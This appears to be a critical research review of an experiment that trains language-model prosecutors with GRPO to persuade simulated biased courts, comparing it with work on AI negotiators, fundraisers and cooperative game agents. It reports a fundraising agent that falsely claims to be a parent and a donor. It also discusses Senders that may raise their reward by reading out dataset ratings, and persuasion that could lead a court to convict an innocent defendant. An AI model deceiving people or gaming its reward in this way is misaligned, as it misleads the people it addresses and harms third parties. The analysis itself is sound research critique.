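Mixed training improves 11 of the 15 results. Motivated courts account for over half of the average gain. They account for more than all of Mistral's gain, because its scores against Bayesian and Grether courts fell from perfect after Bayesian-only training to 0.476 and 0.446 after mixed training. These estimates are rough, with about 20 games per rule, but the perfect scores have no variation between games, and both drops are larger than the confidence intervals allow.

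Affine courts are the hardest for all six trained Senders. Mixed training raises the belief change in these courts by 0.004 to 0.043, which is within the margin of error for each model. It made Llama and Qwen more robust on average over the mixture, but the experiment doesn't show that it reliably improved robustness against the hardest type of court for any of the three models.

The most surprising results are in the first row, where Llama and Qwen do better against Bayesian courts after mixed training than after Bayesian-only training. No Sender could do better against a Bayesian court than one that had fully learned to persuade Bayesians. So Bayesian-only training was either incomplete after 100 steps or had stalled, and mixed training somehow helped the Senders learn something that also works on Bayesians.

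Mistral's score after Bayesian-only training better explains its small overall gain from mixing, because at 0.445 it was already close to the highest score these courts would give. Cheng and colleagues suggest instead that the untrained model had less room to improve because it was already strong, at 0.361 compared with Llama's 0.286. But Qwen started at 0.348, almost the same as Mistral, and gained four times as much from mixing.

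### Courts modelled on real sessions

A second test uses courts based on the historical verdicts. Cheng and colleagues had estimated α and β for each of 446 Old Bailey sessions. They drew pairs of these estimates at random and assigned them to courts that follow Grether's model.

| Sender | Bayesian-only | Mixed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.257 ± 0.021 | 0.440 ± 0.016 | +71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.204 ± 0.022 | 0.344 ± 0.019 | +69% |
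| Mistral-7B | 0.419 ± 0.012 | 0.390 ± 0.020 | −7% |

Llama's and Qwen's gains from mixing are the largest in the experiment, far above the 2.5% to 12% the paper's abstract reports. Mistral gets worse with mixing. Its two intervals just touch, but the drop is probably real because its performance against the Grether courts also fell in the main test. The paper's discussion of this test mentions only Llama and Qwen.

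The fitted courts must be much harder to persuade than the Grether courts in the mixture, since Bayesian-only Llama scored only 0.257 on the fitted courts and 0.434 on the Grether courts. That leaves more room for the two kinds of training to differ. But it is hard to say why the fitted courts are difficult. With a prior of 0.5, α drops out of the formula if the court applies the formula once, and verdicts alone give only a weak estimate of β. The fitted courts may therefore be useful as hard cases even if they don't realistically represent Georgian and Victorian juries.

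The results for the untrained models are also missing, so readers can't tell whether Bayesian-only training helped Qwen a little on these courts, had no effect, or made it worse.

### The most a Sender could earn

A belief that starts at a prior of 0.5 can rise by at most 0.5. The rules for three of the five families allow that full rise. If the evidence is conclusive, Bayesian courts, explanation-based courts, and Grether courts with any β above zero all reach certainty.

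The limit is lower for affine courts, which give their prior a weight of χ. If the court applies the rule once to all the evidence, the limit averages 0.125, about half of what the Senders achieved.

However, a court might apply the rule in each round and treat its last answer as the new prior. Untrained Qwen did this when it played the court in Henry Mankin's trial: it ended the first round at 0.85 and began the second from there. Under this reading, conclusive evidence multiplies the court's remaining doubt by χ in every round:

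doubt after three rounds = 0.5 × χ³

The average of χ³ for χ between 0.5 and 1 is 0.469, so the average doubt falls to 0.234 and the average belief change can reach 0.266. The mixed-trained Senders' results are 0.281 to 0.289, with intervals of about ±0.036, so they are compatible with this limit.

Motivated courts have the same limits under the paper's equation. But the prompt for these courts uses χ as the weight on the Bayesian posterior, so the doubt after three rounds is 0.5 × (1 − χ)³, which averages 0.016.

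| Court's rule | Limit, applied once | Limit, applied in each of three rounds | Mixed-trained Senders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes, Grether, explanation-based | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.446 to 0.500 |
| Affine | 0.125 | 0.266 | 0.281 to 0.289 |
| Motivated, as in the equation | 0.125 | 0.266 | 0.410 to 0.482 |
| Motivated, as in the prompt | 0.375 | 0.484 | 0.410 to 0.482 |

GPT-5-mini may therefore have followed its affine and motivated prompts, but only on the generous assumption that the evidence was conclusive in every round of every trial. The affine prompt also tells the court that its prior "leans towards non-guilty". If the court took that to mean a prior of 0.3, the average limit over three rounds would be only 0.172 above the official prior of 0.5, and the results would again be much too high.

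Even on a generous reading, the Grether courts' beliefs rise more than their β values predict. Mixed-trained Llama and Qwen bring Bayesian courts to a belief of about 0.99. With β drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, the same arguments should raise a Grether court's belief by about 0.42 on average, since courts with a β near zero should hardly move. The actual average increases are 0.496 and 0.498. GPT-5-mini's under-inferring courts apparently ended up almost as certain as its over-inferring ones.

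On the three-round reading, with the motivated rule as the prompt states it, the average limit over the five rules is 0.45. The mixed-trained Senders' simple averages over the rules are 0.443, 0.431 and 0.437, or 96% to 98% of that limit. The overall results in the first table are slightly higher, probably because the 100 games didn't contain equal numbers of each rule. The main test therefore leaves little room for higher scores. It could not show a large advantage for mixing over a Sender as good as Bayesian-only Mistral, or distinguish an excellent Sender from one that is just good enough to make these courts certain.

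### What the Senders learned to write

Cheng and colleagues attribute the gains to more adaptive ways of presenting a case. They report that mixed-trained Qwen explains how each piece of evidence connects to guilt, answers the defence's objections in advance, and admits when evidence is weak while giving a reason to consider it. Bayesian-only Qwen relies more on words such as "irrefutable" and "overwhelming". In their example, a Bayesian court ends at 0.999 with the mixed-trained version and 0.860 with the Bayesian-only version.

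The two printed speeches come from different trials. Bayesian-only Qwen prosecutes Adam Wright for stealing his master's silver. Its main evidence is that Wright pawned a pair of candlesticks twelve days before the alleged theft, but it never explains the date. Mixed-trained Qwen prosecutes Edward Basset for taking three blankets and a sheet from his lodgings. Basset was alone in the room while his landlord was at a funeral, and a neighbour saw him come downstairs with a bundle. Basset would probably be easier for anyone to convict, so the speeches can illustrate the two styles but can't show that one works better.

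Basset's prosecutor also tells the court, "The prosecution strength for this evidence is 0.9", and quotes 0.4 and 0.7 for weaker items, which no human advocate would do. These numbers are presumably the ratings that Gemini attached to the evidence when it prepared the dataset. They would be very useful to a court that has to work out a likelihood ratio from a page of prose, whatever its updating rule. They might be especially effective on motivated courts, which are instructed to move little on weak evidence and a lot on strong evidence. Mixed training helped most with those courts. One speech can't establish how often the Senders did this, but if they did it often, part of the measured gain comes from reading out the dataset's annotations.

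The skill of anticipating objections may have the same origin. Gemini's annotations include a rating and a reason for both the defence and the prosecution, so the Sender may have found the objections in its own case file, though it still has to write a good answer to them.

Better ordering of the evidence is unlikely to explain the difference, at least in these examples. The reasoning of both versions of Qwen includes a plan to start with the strongest item. The program also selects the evidence for each round, so the Sender can only change the order within a speech.

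Causal links are more plausible, because only mixed training includes explanation-based courts. These courts are told to react more strongly when the Sender points out causal links, and not to infer any themselves. But at the values of λ used in training, they overreact so much without links that adding some rarely matters. Consistent with this, the average gain from mixing is smallest on the one rule that explicitly rewards links. If the Senders did learn to connect the evidence, it was probably because connected arguments persuade GPT-5-mini more under any instructions.

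### One speech for every court

Cheng and colleagues' formulas give reason to doubt that their Senders needed different strategies for different courts, though the paper doesn't include this argument.

In the theoretical game, the prosecutor commits to a signalling scheme and can make a "guilty" report more convincing only by issuing it less often. The best frequency depends on how the judge updates their beliefs.

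The trained Senders face no such compromise. They commit to nothing in advance, but write a speech after receiving some evidence and get a higher reward the higher the court's belief ends up. Suppose speech A would take a Bayesian court to 0.9 and speech B would take it to 0.8. An affine court with χ = 0.5 would end at 0.70 after A and 0.65 after B. An under-inferring court with β = 0.5 would end at 0.75 and 0.67, and an over-inferring one with β = 2 at 0.99 and 0.94. Speech A leads to a higher belief in every court because, under each of these rules, the court's belief rises with the Bayesian posterior. The best speech for a Bayesian court is therefore also the best for the others, so a Sender has no reason to hedge or to find out which court it faces.

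The argument has some gaps:

- Explanation-based courts also respond to causal links. A Bayesian court ignores the links, so a Sender can include them for everyone's benefit when the evidence points to guilt. When the evidence slightly favours the defence, links make an explanation-based court surer of innocence, and the Sender should leave them out.
- If a Grether court updates after each round, α determines whether early or late evidence counts more. A Sender might then want to put its effort into different rounds for different courts.
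- A Sender can't predict exactly how a court will take a speech. Suppose a bold speech takes a Bayesian to 0.99 half the time and to 0.60 the other half, while a careful one always takes it to 0.78. The bold speech has the better average with a Bayesian, at 0.795. With an over-inferring court (β = 2), the bold speech averages 0.85 and the careful one 0.93.
- GPT-5-mini doesn't follow the formulas closely, and its prompts for different rules may make it sensitive to different features of a speech.

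These gaps leave some room for strategies that depend on the court, but much less than the theory of persuasion would suggest. As the bold and careful speeches show, hedging would matter only if the Sender had to choose between a higher average and a safer result.

A Sender that hedges gives up some success with Bayesian courts to do better with others, as the theoretical prosecutor gives up five percentage points. Mistral fits this pattern, since it did worse with Bayesian courts and much better with motivated ones. Llama and Qwen did better with both, so hedging can't be the main explanation for their gains.

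### Whether the Senders adapt to the court

A Sender might instead work out what kind of court it faces and adjust. The printed Sender prompt describes the court as Bayesian, which is false in four out of five mixed games, so the Sender would have to infer the court's actual type from the replies to its first two speeches and adjust its second and third.

Identifying the court's bias may be easier than it sounds, because simulated courts' replies tend to include the rule they apply. In the Mankin trial, where Qwen plays the court, one sentence of its justification begins "After applying the alpha-beta model". If the Sender's transcript includes such justifications, the Sender can read the bias directly, and one that learned to rely on this would be unable to identify a human judge's bias. Cheng and colleagues don't specify which parts of the court's reply the Sender sees.

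Research on other persuasion tasks suggests that adapting to the listener can help. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) describes a system that estimates the listener's personality after every turn and uses the estimate to choose its next strategy, which consistently increased its reward. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) argues that people resist for distinct reasons, such as a threat to their identity or a dislike of being told what to do, and that each reason calls for a different approach. This kind of resistance is more complex than any in the Old Bailey game. Someone who feels pushed around may become less persuadable as the argument gets more forceful, so the reasoning about speeches A and B would fail for her. None of the five updating rules produces this reaction in the form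 used to train the Senders.

The Old Bailey Senders show little sign of adaptation. The strengths that Cheng and colleagues point out in mixed-trained Qwen all appear in a first-round speech, written before the court had said anything. They are probably general improvements in advocacy, learned from varied courts and used on every court.

### Courts that keep the rewards unequal

The remaining explanation is that mixed training might help simply because it produces fewer ties in reward. GRPO gets no learning signal from a trial when all four attempts earn the same reward.

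Recent work on GRPO supports the general mechanism. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the mechanism from the algorithm's formulas and adds that training therefore concentrates on tasks where the model sometimes does well and sometimes doesn't. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) analyzes simple pass-or-fail rewards and finds that the learning signal is strongest when half the attempts pass. According to *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026), the problem grows during training because a better model more often gets the maximum reward on all its attempts.

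Bayesian-only Mistral seems to have reached that stage. Its belief change with Bayesian courts was 0.500 with an interval of ±0.000, so practically every court ended up certain of guilt, and further Bayesian-only training would mostly have produced ties. The same Sender's results with motivated courts still varied a great deal, with an interval of ±0.104, though this variation is between different games and might be smaller between four attempts at one game.

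Near-ties may be just as harmful. In its standard form, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so it rescales small differences to the same size as large ones:

| Rewards of four attempts | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.35, 0.35, 0.50 | −1.4, 0, 0, +1.4 |
| 0.48, 0.49, 0.49, 0.50 | −1.4, 0, 0, +1.4 |

In the first group, the best attempt was probably a better speech than the others. In the second, the court may have given 0.99 instead of 0.98 for no particular reason. The algorithm changes the Sender's weights just as much in both cases, so a Sender whose scores are already near the maximum can end up learning from noise.

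Stubbornness in an affine court lowers the Sender's rewards but doesn't solve this problem. If the court applies the rule once, every reward is 1 − χ times what a Bayesian court would have given. With χ = 0.8, rewards of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 become 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor, so the Sender would learn the same thing from an affine court that follows the rule exactly as from a Bayesian one. Four equal rewards of 0.5 become four equal rewards of 0.1, which are still tied. The Sender would learn less from a noisy affine court, because the differences between speeches shrink while the noise stays the same. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes the related point that a tie stops learning even when all the attempts are bad, so a court that never changes its belief is as useless for training as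 one that is always convinced.

Under-inferring courts are more useful. Suppose four speeches would take a Bayesian to 0.98, 0.99, 0.995 and 0.999. A court with β = 0.3 would end at 0.76, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.89. This range is more than six times as wide, so noise of a percentage point or two would no longer hide which speech was best. But GPT-5-mini's Grether courts hardly under-inferred against the best Senders, so they may have offered little of this benefit late in training.

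Ties contribute nothing to training, so the courts that still respond to differences between speeches dominate it, even if the program draws all five rules equally often. *EP-GRPO* (2026) cites a similar imbalance in multi-task training, where the share of prompts with no learning signal differs drastically from task to task. Judging by how GPT-5-mini behaved, its motivated courts are the most likely to dominate. They were harder to convince than Bayesian courts, their beliefs varied widely, and they yielded the biggest improvements from mixing.

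This account would also explain Mistral's losses. If most of its Bayesian games ended in ties, they did little to preserve what worked on Bayesian courts, while the motivated games kept changing its weights. Some loss on the courts it had already mastered would be unsurprising. The explanation is less clear for Llama and Qwen, which scored 0.454 and 0.431 with Bayesian courts after Bayesian-only training, so many of their groups may still have had unequal rewards. With longer training, they might have caught up with the mixed-trained Senders. Cheng and colleagues don't report how often the four rewards were equal, although their training logs should contain this information.

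They also say that the program draws the court's rule in each episode, but not whether all four attempts at a trial face the same rule. If the attempts face different rules, rewards in mixed training would rarely tie, but many of the differences would come from the courts rather than from the speeches.

### Runs that could decide between the explanations

The published comparison has two conditions, too few to distinguish between these explanations. More runs with the same trials and number of steps could distinguish between them.

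| Control run | What it tests | Result to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian-only training that replaces every group with equal rewards | Ties | The gap to mixed training closes |
| Training against one non-Bayesian rule, such as Grether's with β = 0.3 | Difficulty without variety | The Sender does as well on the whole mixture as a mixed-trained one |
| Bayesian-only training with five differently worded prompts | Variety of wording | The Sender improves as much as with five rules |
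| Mixed training in which the Sender's prompt names the court's true rule | The value of adapting | The informed Sender beats the ordinary mixed-trained one |
| Mixed-trained Senders tested without the court's replies in the transcript | Whether they adapt already | Belief change falls after the first round |
| Both kinds of training without Gemini's ratings in the Sender's prompt | Reading out annotations | The gain from mixing shrinks |

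The first run would be easy to set up with dynamic sampling, a standard remedy that finds groups with equal rewards and samples again. *EP-GRPO* credits it to an earlier method named DAPO. It would also be useful to extend Bayesian-only training until its test results stop improving. If the longer run closed the gap, the benefit of mixing would be faster learning, which is still worth having but differs from preparing agents for irrational listeners.

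A simpler experiment needs no training. The six trained Senders could each write a first-round speech for the same 100 trials, and GPT-5-mini could judge every speech under all five rules. That takes 3,000 replies, compared with about 19,200 for a single training run. If the speeches rank in nearly the same order under every rule, the same speeches work best whatever the rule, and neither hedging nor adapting can explain much of the gain. If the order changes from rule to rule, the Senders could benefit from knowing which rule the judge uses.

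## Varied partners in negotiation, fundraising dialogue and cooperative games

Cheng and colleagues trained prosecutors but no negotiators, so their results don't show whether practising on varied people also helps an agent that bargains over a price. There is some reason to expect a larger gain in bargaining, because a buyer who offers every seller enough to satisfy a stubborn one overpays the easy-going ones, whereas a prosecutor loses little by making the same strong speech to every court. Researchers have tried varied partners in price bargaining, fundraising conversations and cooperative games, and some of their tests involved real people.

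### Four biases in one price negotiation

Suppose a seller owns a used bicycle that is worth $150 to her. A buyer wants it for a tour that starts today, so it is worth $300 to him now but only $200 tomorrow. He makes an offer today. If she refuses, she names a final price tomorrow, which he can accept or reject. An unbiased seller works out that he would pay up to $200 tomorrow, so she refuses any lower offer today. His best offer is therefore $200 (assuming she accepts when both choices are equally good).

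**Anchoring** pulls a later estimate toward an earlier number. Suppose the seller isn't sure what the buyer would pay tomorrow. Without an anchor she would estimate $200, but she gives a quarter of the weight to a number she already has in mind. If that number is her own listing price of $280, her estimate is 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 280 = $220, and the buyer has to offer $220 today. If he has opened with a bid of $100, her estimate is $175, and he only has to offer that much. The formula is the same as for affine distortion, with the anchor as the reference belief, but here the buyer can choose the anchor by bidding first.

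**Loss aversion** means giving losses more weight than equal gains. If the seller treats parting with the bicycle as a loss and multiplies its value by 1.5, she won't sell for less than $225. A multiplier of 1.25 changes nothing, because it puts her minimum at $187.50, which is less than the $200 she can already get by waiting. A multiplier of 2.25, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated in 1992 from choices between gambles, raises her minimum to $337.50, and no deal is possible.

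**Fairness concerns** make people turn down profitable offers. In economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's 1999 model, people dislike gaining less than the other person. Suppose the seller loses a dollar's worth of satisfaction for every dollar the buyer gains beyond what she gains. At $200 she gains $50 and he gains $100, so the $50 difference cancels out her gain. She would rather charge him $200 tomorrow, when he gains nothing. The lowest price she accepts today is about $217. If he hides how badly he needs the bicycle today, she has no reason to object to $200.

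**Limited look-ahead** helps the buyer. A seller who doesn't think about tomorrow compares his offer only with keeping the bicycle, so she accepts $150.

| Seller | Buyer's best offer | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | $200 | $100 | $50 |
| Anchored on her listing price of $280 | $220 | $80 | $70 |
| Anchored on his opening bid of $100 | $175 | $125 | $25 |
| Loss-averse, multiplier of 1.5 | $225 | $75 | $75 |
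| Concerned about fairness | $217 | $83 | $67 |
| Doesn't look ahead | $150 | $150 | $0 |

Suppose the buyer meets the unbiased, loss-averse, fairness-minded and short-sighted sellers equally often. If he can't tell them apart, offering everyone $200 closes half the deals and gains him $50 on average, while offering $225 closes every deal and gains him $75. If he could recognise each type, he would gain about $102 on average. A negotiator can therefore profit from making an offer that every type accepts, and profit more from working out which type he faces. In a longer negotiation he can learn from each refusal, provided the seller doesn't walk away.

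### Forty simulated users instead of one

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Strength Lies in Differences!*, compared training a dialogue agent with one simulated partner and with many. The agent either buys something from a classified ad or asks for a donation to Save the Children. A language model writes its messages, and a small network chooses the strategy for each one, such as proposing a counter-price or telling a personal story. Only the network learns, first by imitating the strategies in human conversations and then by practising in 1,000 conversations of up to ten rounds with simulated users.

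The network receives a reward of 1 for a donation, -1 for a failed conversation and -0.1 for each turn. For a purchase, the reward is the buyer's share of the gap between the two target prices. In one case, the seller wants $285 for a road bike and the buyer wants to pay $142, so a price of $213.50 gives a reward of 0.5.

In the varied condition, the agent practises on 40 simulated users. GPT-4 wrote their descriptions from combinations of five personality traits and four decision-making styles. The users' instructions list ways to resist, such as doubting the charity's honesty, saying they can't afford to donate, or stalling. In the other condition, the agent practises on one fixed user without a persona. Each condition has one version with a second feature and one without it. With this feature, GPT-3.5 predicts what the other person wants and will do next, and the network uses the prediction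 to choose a strategy.

They then tested the agents on simulated users from the same 20 combinations of trait and style. The table shows how often the agents reached a deal or obtained a promise to donate.

| Practice partners | Deals, without guesses | Deals, with guesses | Donations, without guesses | Donations, with guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed user | 58.6% | 57.7% | 32.3% | 44.0% |
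| Ten personas | 63.8% | 67.0% | 47.0% | 47.3% |
| Forty users | 69.9% | 68.9% | 51.3% | 55.3% |

Training with forty simulated users instead of one raises the deal rate by 11 percentage points in both versions, and the donation rate by 19 points in one version and 11 in the other. The language model without any trained network reached a deal in 44.4% of cases and got a donation in 9.3%.

The buyer doesn't seem to get better prices, though. With guesses, its average share of the price gap rises from 0.351 to 0.410, but these averages count every failed negotiation as zero. Dividing by the deal rate gives the share in completed deals, which goes from 0.608 to 0.595. On the $285 road bike, that is a price of about $198 after practice on one user and $200 after practice on forty. The gain comes from closing more deals, as it does for the buyer who offers everyone $225. (The extra deals may involve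 tougher sellers, in which case prices from the easier ones could have improved a little.)

The fixed user differs from the others in difficulty as well as number. Zhang and colleagues note that a single simulated user often tries to please, while the 40 users, like those in the test, have instructions to resist. An agent that practised on one stubborn user might therefore have done as well as one that practised on 40. Some of the benefit probably comes from variety, though, because the ten personas also resist and the 40 users still give better results than the ten in all four columns. The researchers report no margins of error, and the smallest improvement, from 67.0% to 68.9%, could easily be noise.

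Their training curves also suggest that longer training on one type of listener would not close the gap in performance with other people, a question Cheng and colleagues leave open. The agent trained with one user improved faster during the first 400 conversations, but the agent trained with forty users overtook it after about 500. In price bargaining, the single-user agent got worse after about 600.

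Single-user practice also helped much more with some types than with others, raising the donation rate from 13% to 47% among simulated users high in openness but only from 10% to 12% among neurotic ones. The agent with forty users and guesses improved across all the types. To see whether it adapted, Zhang and colleagues turned each conversation's sequence of strategies into a point on a map and measured the distances between points. For this agent, conversations were on average 16.1 apart when the users were of the same type and 20.3 apart when they were of different types. For the single-user agent without guesses, the distances were 19.4 and 17.3, so its choices showed no sign of adapting to the user's type. t-SNE, the method used to make the map, can distort distances, but the difference between the agents is consistent with their success rates. It is better evidence of adaptation than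 anything in the Old Bailey experiment.

Adapting to a user can involve making false claims. In one printed example, a simulated user objects that he has his own children to support, and the agent falsely claims that it is a parent too and that it has given $100 to the cause.

To test with humans, Zhang and colleagues hired 20 crowdworkers to talk to three agents: the untrained model, the single-user agent without guesses, and the agent with both forty users and guesses. They collected 50 conversations per agent and report that the last agent did much better than the other two on both tasks. Because it differed from the single-user agent in both its training users and its use of guesses, the comparison can't separate the effect of varied training from the effect of guesses. The single-user agent wasn't consistently better with people than the untrained model. In price bargaining, it closed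 more deals but took more rounds.

### A donor's estimated personality

*Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* trains an agent on the same charity task. The agent re-estimates the listener's personality as a set of 81 numbers after every turn, and it chooses among 27 strategies. It usually answers with a suitable sentence from a collection of real fundraising conversations. The training data include 1,000 conversations with a donor simulated by a Mistral model.

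The researchers compared six versions of the agent in 240 conversations each. Personality estimates led to higher rewards. Adding a penalty when donors agreed and then changed their minds reduced such reversals and slightly increased donations.

However, these outcomes are predictions by other networks, which explain 15.5% of the variance in real donations, 6.3% in changes of mind and 1.5% in agreement to donate. The last figure isn't reliably different from zero. Because these predictions are weak, an agent can raise its predicted reward without persuading anyone. The study didn't test the agent with people or compare varied donors with a single donor, so it is only tentative evidence that estimating personality helps.

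The simulated donor was also very easy to convince. In the printed example, she says the cause sounds important, agrees with everything and offers to contribute. When the fundraiser asks how much she would like to give, she asks him whether $2 would feel comfortable for him and tells him how many children it could feed.

### Language-model negotiators in 2026

More recent work trains stronger negotiators, but mostly without testing what varied practice partners add. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a trained buyer faces three difficult sellers: one who begs for a higher price, one who insults and threatens, and one who refuses almost everything. The buyer achieved a positive surplus (an economic gain from trading) against all three. Against the insulting seller, it scored 0.501, more than three times the score of the best reasoning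 models. But those models had no negotiation training, so the comparison measures the value of training as a whole. The comparison still shows that a negotiator can learn to resist emotional pressure that works on much larger models.

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) gives some evidence that training in one setting can help a negotiator in others, even against an unfamiliar counterpart. The researchers fine-tuned an open model, gpt-oss-20b, to imitate negotiations that people had preferred, instead of using reinforcement learning. All the examples came from one type of market, in which sellers deceive, and from opponents in the GPT and Gemini families. In tests against an unfamiliar DeepSeek seller across nine types of market, the model consistently did better than ReAct, a method that prompts a model to reason before each action. A model trained on all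 nine might have done better still, so the result doesn't count against varied training.

Commercial systems have varied other parts of the training. *Teaching LLM To Be Persuasive* (2026) describes an agent that negotiates prices for online travel agencies. Its reward combines a model of human preferences, the verdict of a language-model judge, and fixed rules that check numbers and forbid excessive promises. Three experts evaluated the agent using 30 live conversations and 45 difficult cases. They rated its conversations 4.63 on average, 0.33 higher than those of an agent trained with ordinary GRPO. The improvement comes from better scoring, and the paper makes no claim about varied customers.

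*AI-Salesman* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2026) simulates customers with different personas, but only to write 2,000 example sales calls. During training, the agent gets a higher reward when its reasoning makes an expert's reply more likely and when its own reply resembles the expert's. It may learn how experts handle different customers, but because no customer reacts to its replies, it can't discover a better response than the experts' and isn't penalised for a reply that would have ended the call.

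### Partners who share the goal

Practising with varied partners is an older idea in cooperative games, where it solves a slightly different problem. In self-play, an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. Two copies may both learn to walk clockwise around a kitchen so they never collide, but either will block a human who walks anticlockwise.

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) tested training with varied partners in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it, and they receive the same reward for every delivery. The researchers trained 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random start. They saved three versions of each (untrained, half-trained and fully trained) and trained a new agent to cook with all 96. The saved partners no longer learned,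 so the new agent had to adapt to them.

Variety in the practice partners' skill mattered most. When paired with a model that imitates human players, the new agent delivered 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 if it had practised only with fully trained partners. When paired with a partner that moved at random, it delivered 8.6 and 1.0 respectively. Also varying the partners' network designs brought no further improvement. More partners helped up to a point, with deliveries rising from 8.4 after practice with 4 self-play agents to 10.6 with 32 and 10.8 with 128.

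A random partner is useful practice here because one cook can deliver soup alone in most of the kitchens. A Sender learns nothing similar from arguing with someone who never changes her mind, so the lesson about including very poor partners doesn't transfer directly to persuasion.

Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online, who each played 20 one-minute games with a rotating set of agents. At ten cents per dish, their average bonus of $6.74 implies about 67 dishes, or 3.4 per game. Teams with the new agent delivered significantly more than teams with any of three alternatives:

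| How the alternative agent trained | New agent's lead in deliveries, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| With copies of itself | 12.3 |
| In a group of 32 agents that learned together | 8.2 |
| With a model that imitates human players | 7.8 |

The second row shows that adding more partners isn't enough, because agents that learn together tend to develop the same habits. The third row is more surprising, since varied artificial partners were better practice than one realistic partner, the imitation model. But that model had learned from few recorded games and was imperfect. People also preferred the new agent to the one trained with the imitation model, though the result was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047).

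All 32 of these partners were trying to win the game, but people may want something else. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, give the example of a kitchen where cooks can make onion soup or tomato soup. The tomatoes are further away, so every self-play agent makes onion soup. An agent trained with such partners keeps putting onions in the pot when a human is trying to make tomato soup, and ruins the soup.

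Their solution is to give each practice partner its own hidden reward:

hidden reward = w₁ × (count of event 1) + w₂ × (count of event 2) + …

The events include picking up an onion and delivering a soup, and the weights are random. A partner with a large weight on tomatoes will fetch tomatoes even when this lowers the team's score. The researchers train each partner, remove near-duplicates, and combine the rest with an equal number of partners trained to win, for a pool of 36. They prove that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward can reproduce it. The proof doesn't cover people who adjust to their partner during the game, as most people probably do.

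With a scripted partner who only puts tomatoes in the pot, the resulting agent scored 277.9, compared with 15.6 to 23.3 for agents whose partners had all wanted to win. Yu and colleagues then divided 60 volunteers among five kitchens. The results depended on the kitchen:

- In the two simplest kitchens, all the agents did about equally well with people.
- In a kitchen where passing onions across a counter saves time, the new agent did significantly better.
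- In a kitchen with three pots and several kinds of order, it scored 382.5, compared with 316.8 to 323.5 for the others, a lead of 18% over the best of them.
- In the kitchen with distant tomatoes, when people chose to make onion soup, it scored 340.3, while the best alternative scored 343.7.

The last result suggests that practising with odd partners barely reduced performance with ordinary ones. With five groups, there were only about 12 people per kitchen, but it makes sense that varied partners helped in the more complex kitchens, where there was more than one reasonable way to play. The Old Bailey game may be more like the simple kitchens if the same speech works best on every court.

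### Diplomacy and human habits

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They need allies, but only one can win outright. An earlier agent trained by self-play without human data was better than humans in a two-player version, but played the full game poorly with anyone except copies of itself.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept their agent close to human play. ("No-press" means that the players can't talk and have to signal through their moves.) They first trained a model to imitate human games. During planning, each player then maximises:

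expected score − λ × (Kullback–Leibler distance from the imitation model)

This penalty keeps the simulated players close to what people do, while the similar one used to train the Old Bailey Senders kept them close to an original language model. Once planning settles, the probability of a move is proportional to how often people choose it times e^(score/λ). Suppose people choose a familiar move 90% of the time and an unusual one 10% of the time, with expected scores of 0.30 and 0.35. A player with λ = 0.1 chooses the unusual move 15% of the time, and a player with λ = 0.01 chooses it 94% of the time.

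Bakhtin and colleagues vary the players by drawing each one's λ at random, so the agent plans for a population in which some players follow habit and others calculate. The agent expects human behaviour from the others, but its own λ is low, so it looks for the best response to that behaviour.

Two versions played in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one artificial player and six humans, all anonymous. The two versions had the highest average scores of the 48 participants who played more than two games, and ranked first and third on a rating that accounts for the strength of opponents. The tournament is strong evidence that the method as a whole works with real people, but it doesn't separate the effect of varying λ from that of using human data.

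Meta's later agent Cicero combined this kind of planning with a language model that negotiates in English. In a 2022 paper in *Science*, its developers reported that over 40 games in an online league, it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Like a persuasion agent, Cicero had to influence people through conversation, and its proposals could help or harm the other players.

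### Shared and opposed interests

In each of these tasks, an agent can adjust too closely to the partner it practised with, whether that partner always cooks onions, never resists a request or plays like a copy of the agent. This part of the analogy with persuasion holds. The need for varied partners depends on how far the players' interests conflict. In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy doesn't lose on average whatever the opponent does, so an agent can learn by self-play and ignore human habits. Bargaining over a price has no such guarantee, because a failed deal leaves both sides worse off.

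The two settings also differ in how practice partners are created. In *Overcooked*, the rules and the reward are enough to produce competent partners, and random weights produce eccentric ones. The rules of a trial don't determine how a juror responds to a pawnbroker's testimony, so someone has to model that response with a formula, a prompt or human data. Training with a varied set of wrong formulas may be poor preparation for real jurors. The cooking experiments varied partners' skill and goals, whereas Cheng and colleagues varied how listeners interpret evidence.

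The largest difference is what a higher reward means for the other person. A cook who adapts to her partner's love of tomatoes raises a score they share, and the partner can say afterwards whether she enjoyed the game. In the bicycle sale, a buyer who offers everyone $200 makes no deal with the loss-averse seller, so adapting to her raises her gain from nothing to $75. Adapting to the short-sighted seller cuts that seller's gain from $50 to nothing. The buyer uses the same skill in both cases, and his reward counts only his own gain. Closing more deals usually helps both parties, but taking a bigger share of each deal helps only the buyer.

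A seller can see the price and refuse it, but a court that has moved from 0.5 to 0.99 can't see whether the defendant is guilty. If he is innocent, the Sender gets the same reward, but the court would have made a serious mistake, and most of the harm would fall on the defendant, who took no part in the conversation.

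## Whether the gains carry over to other models, stronger models and humans

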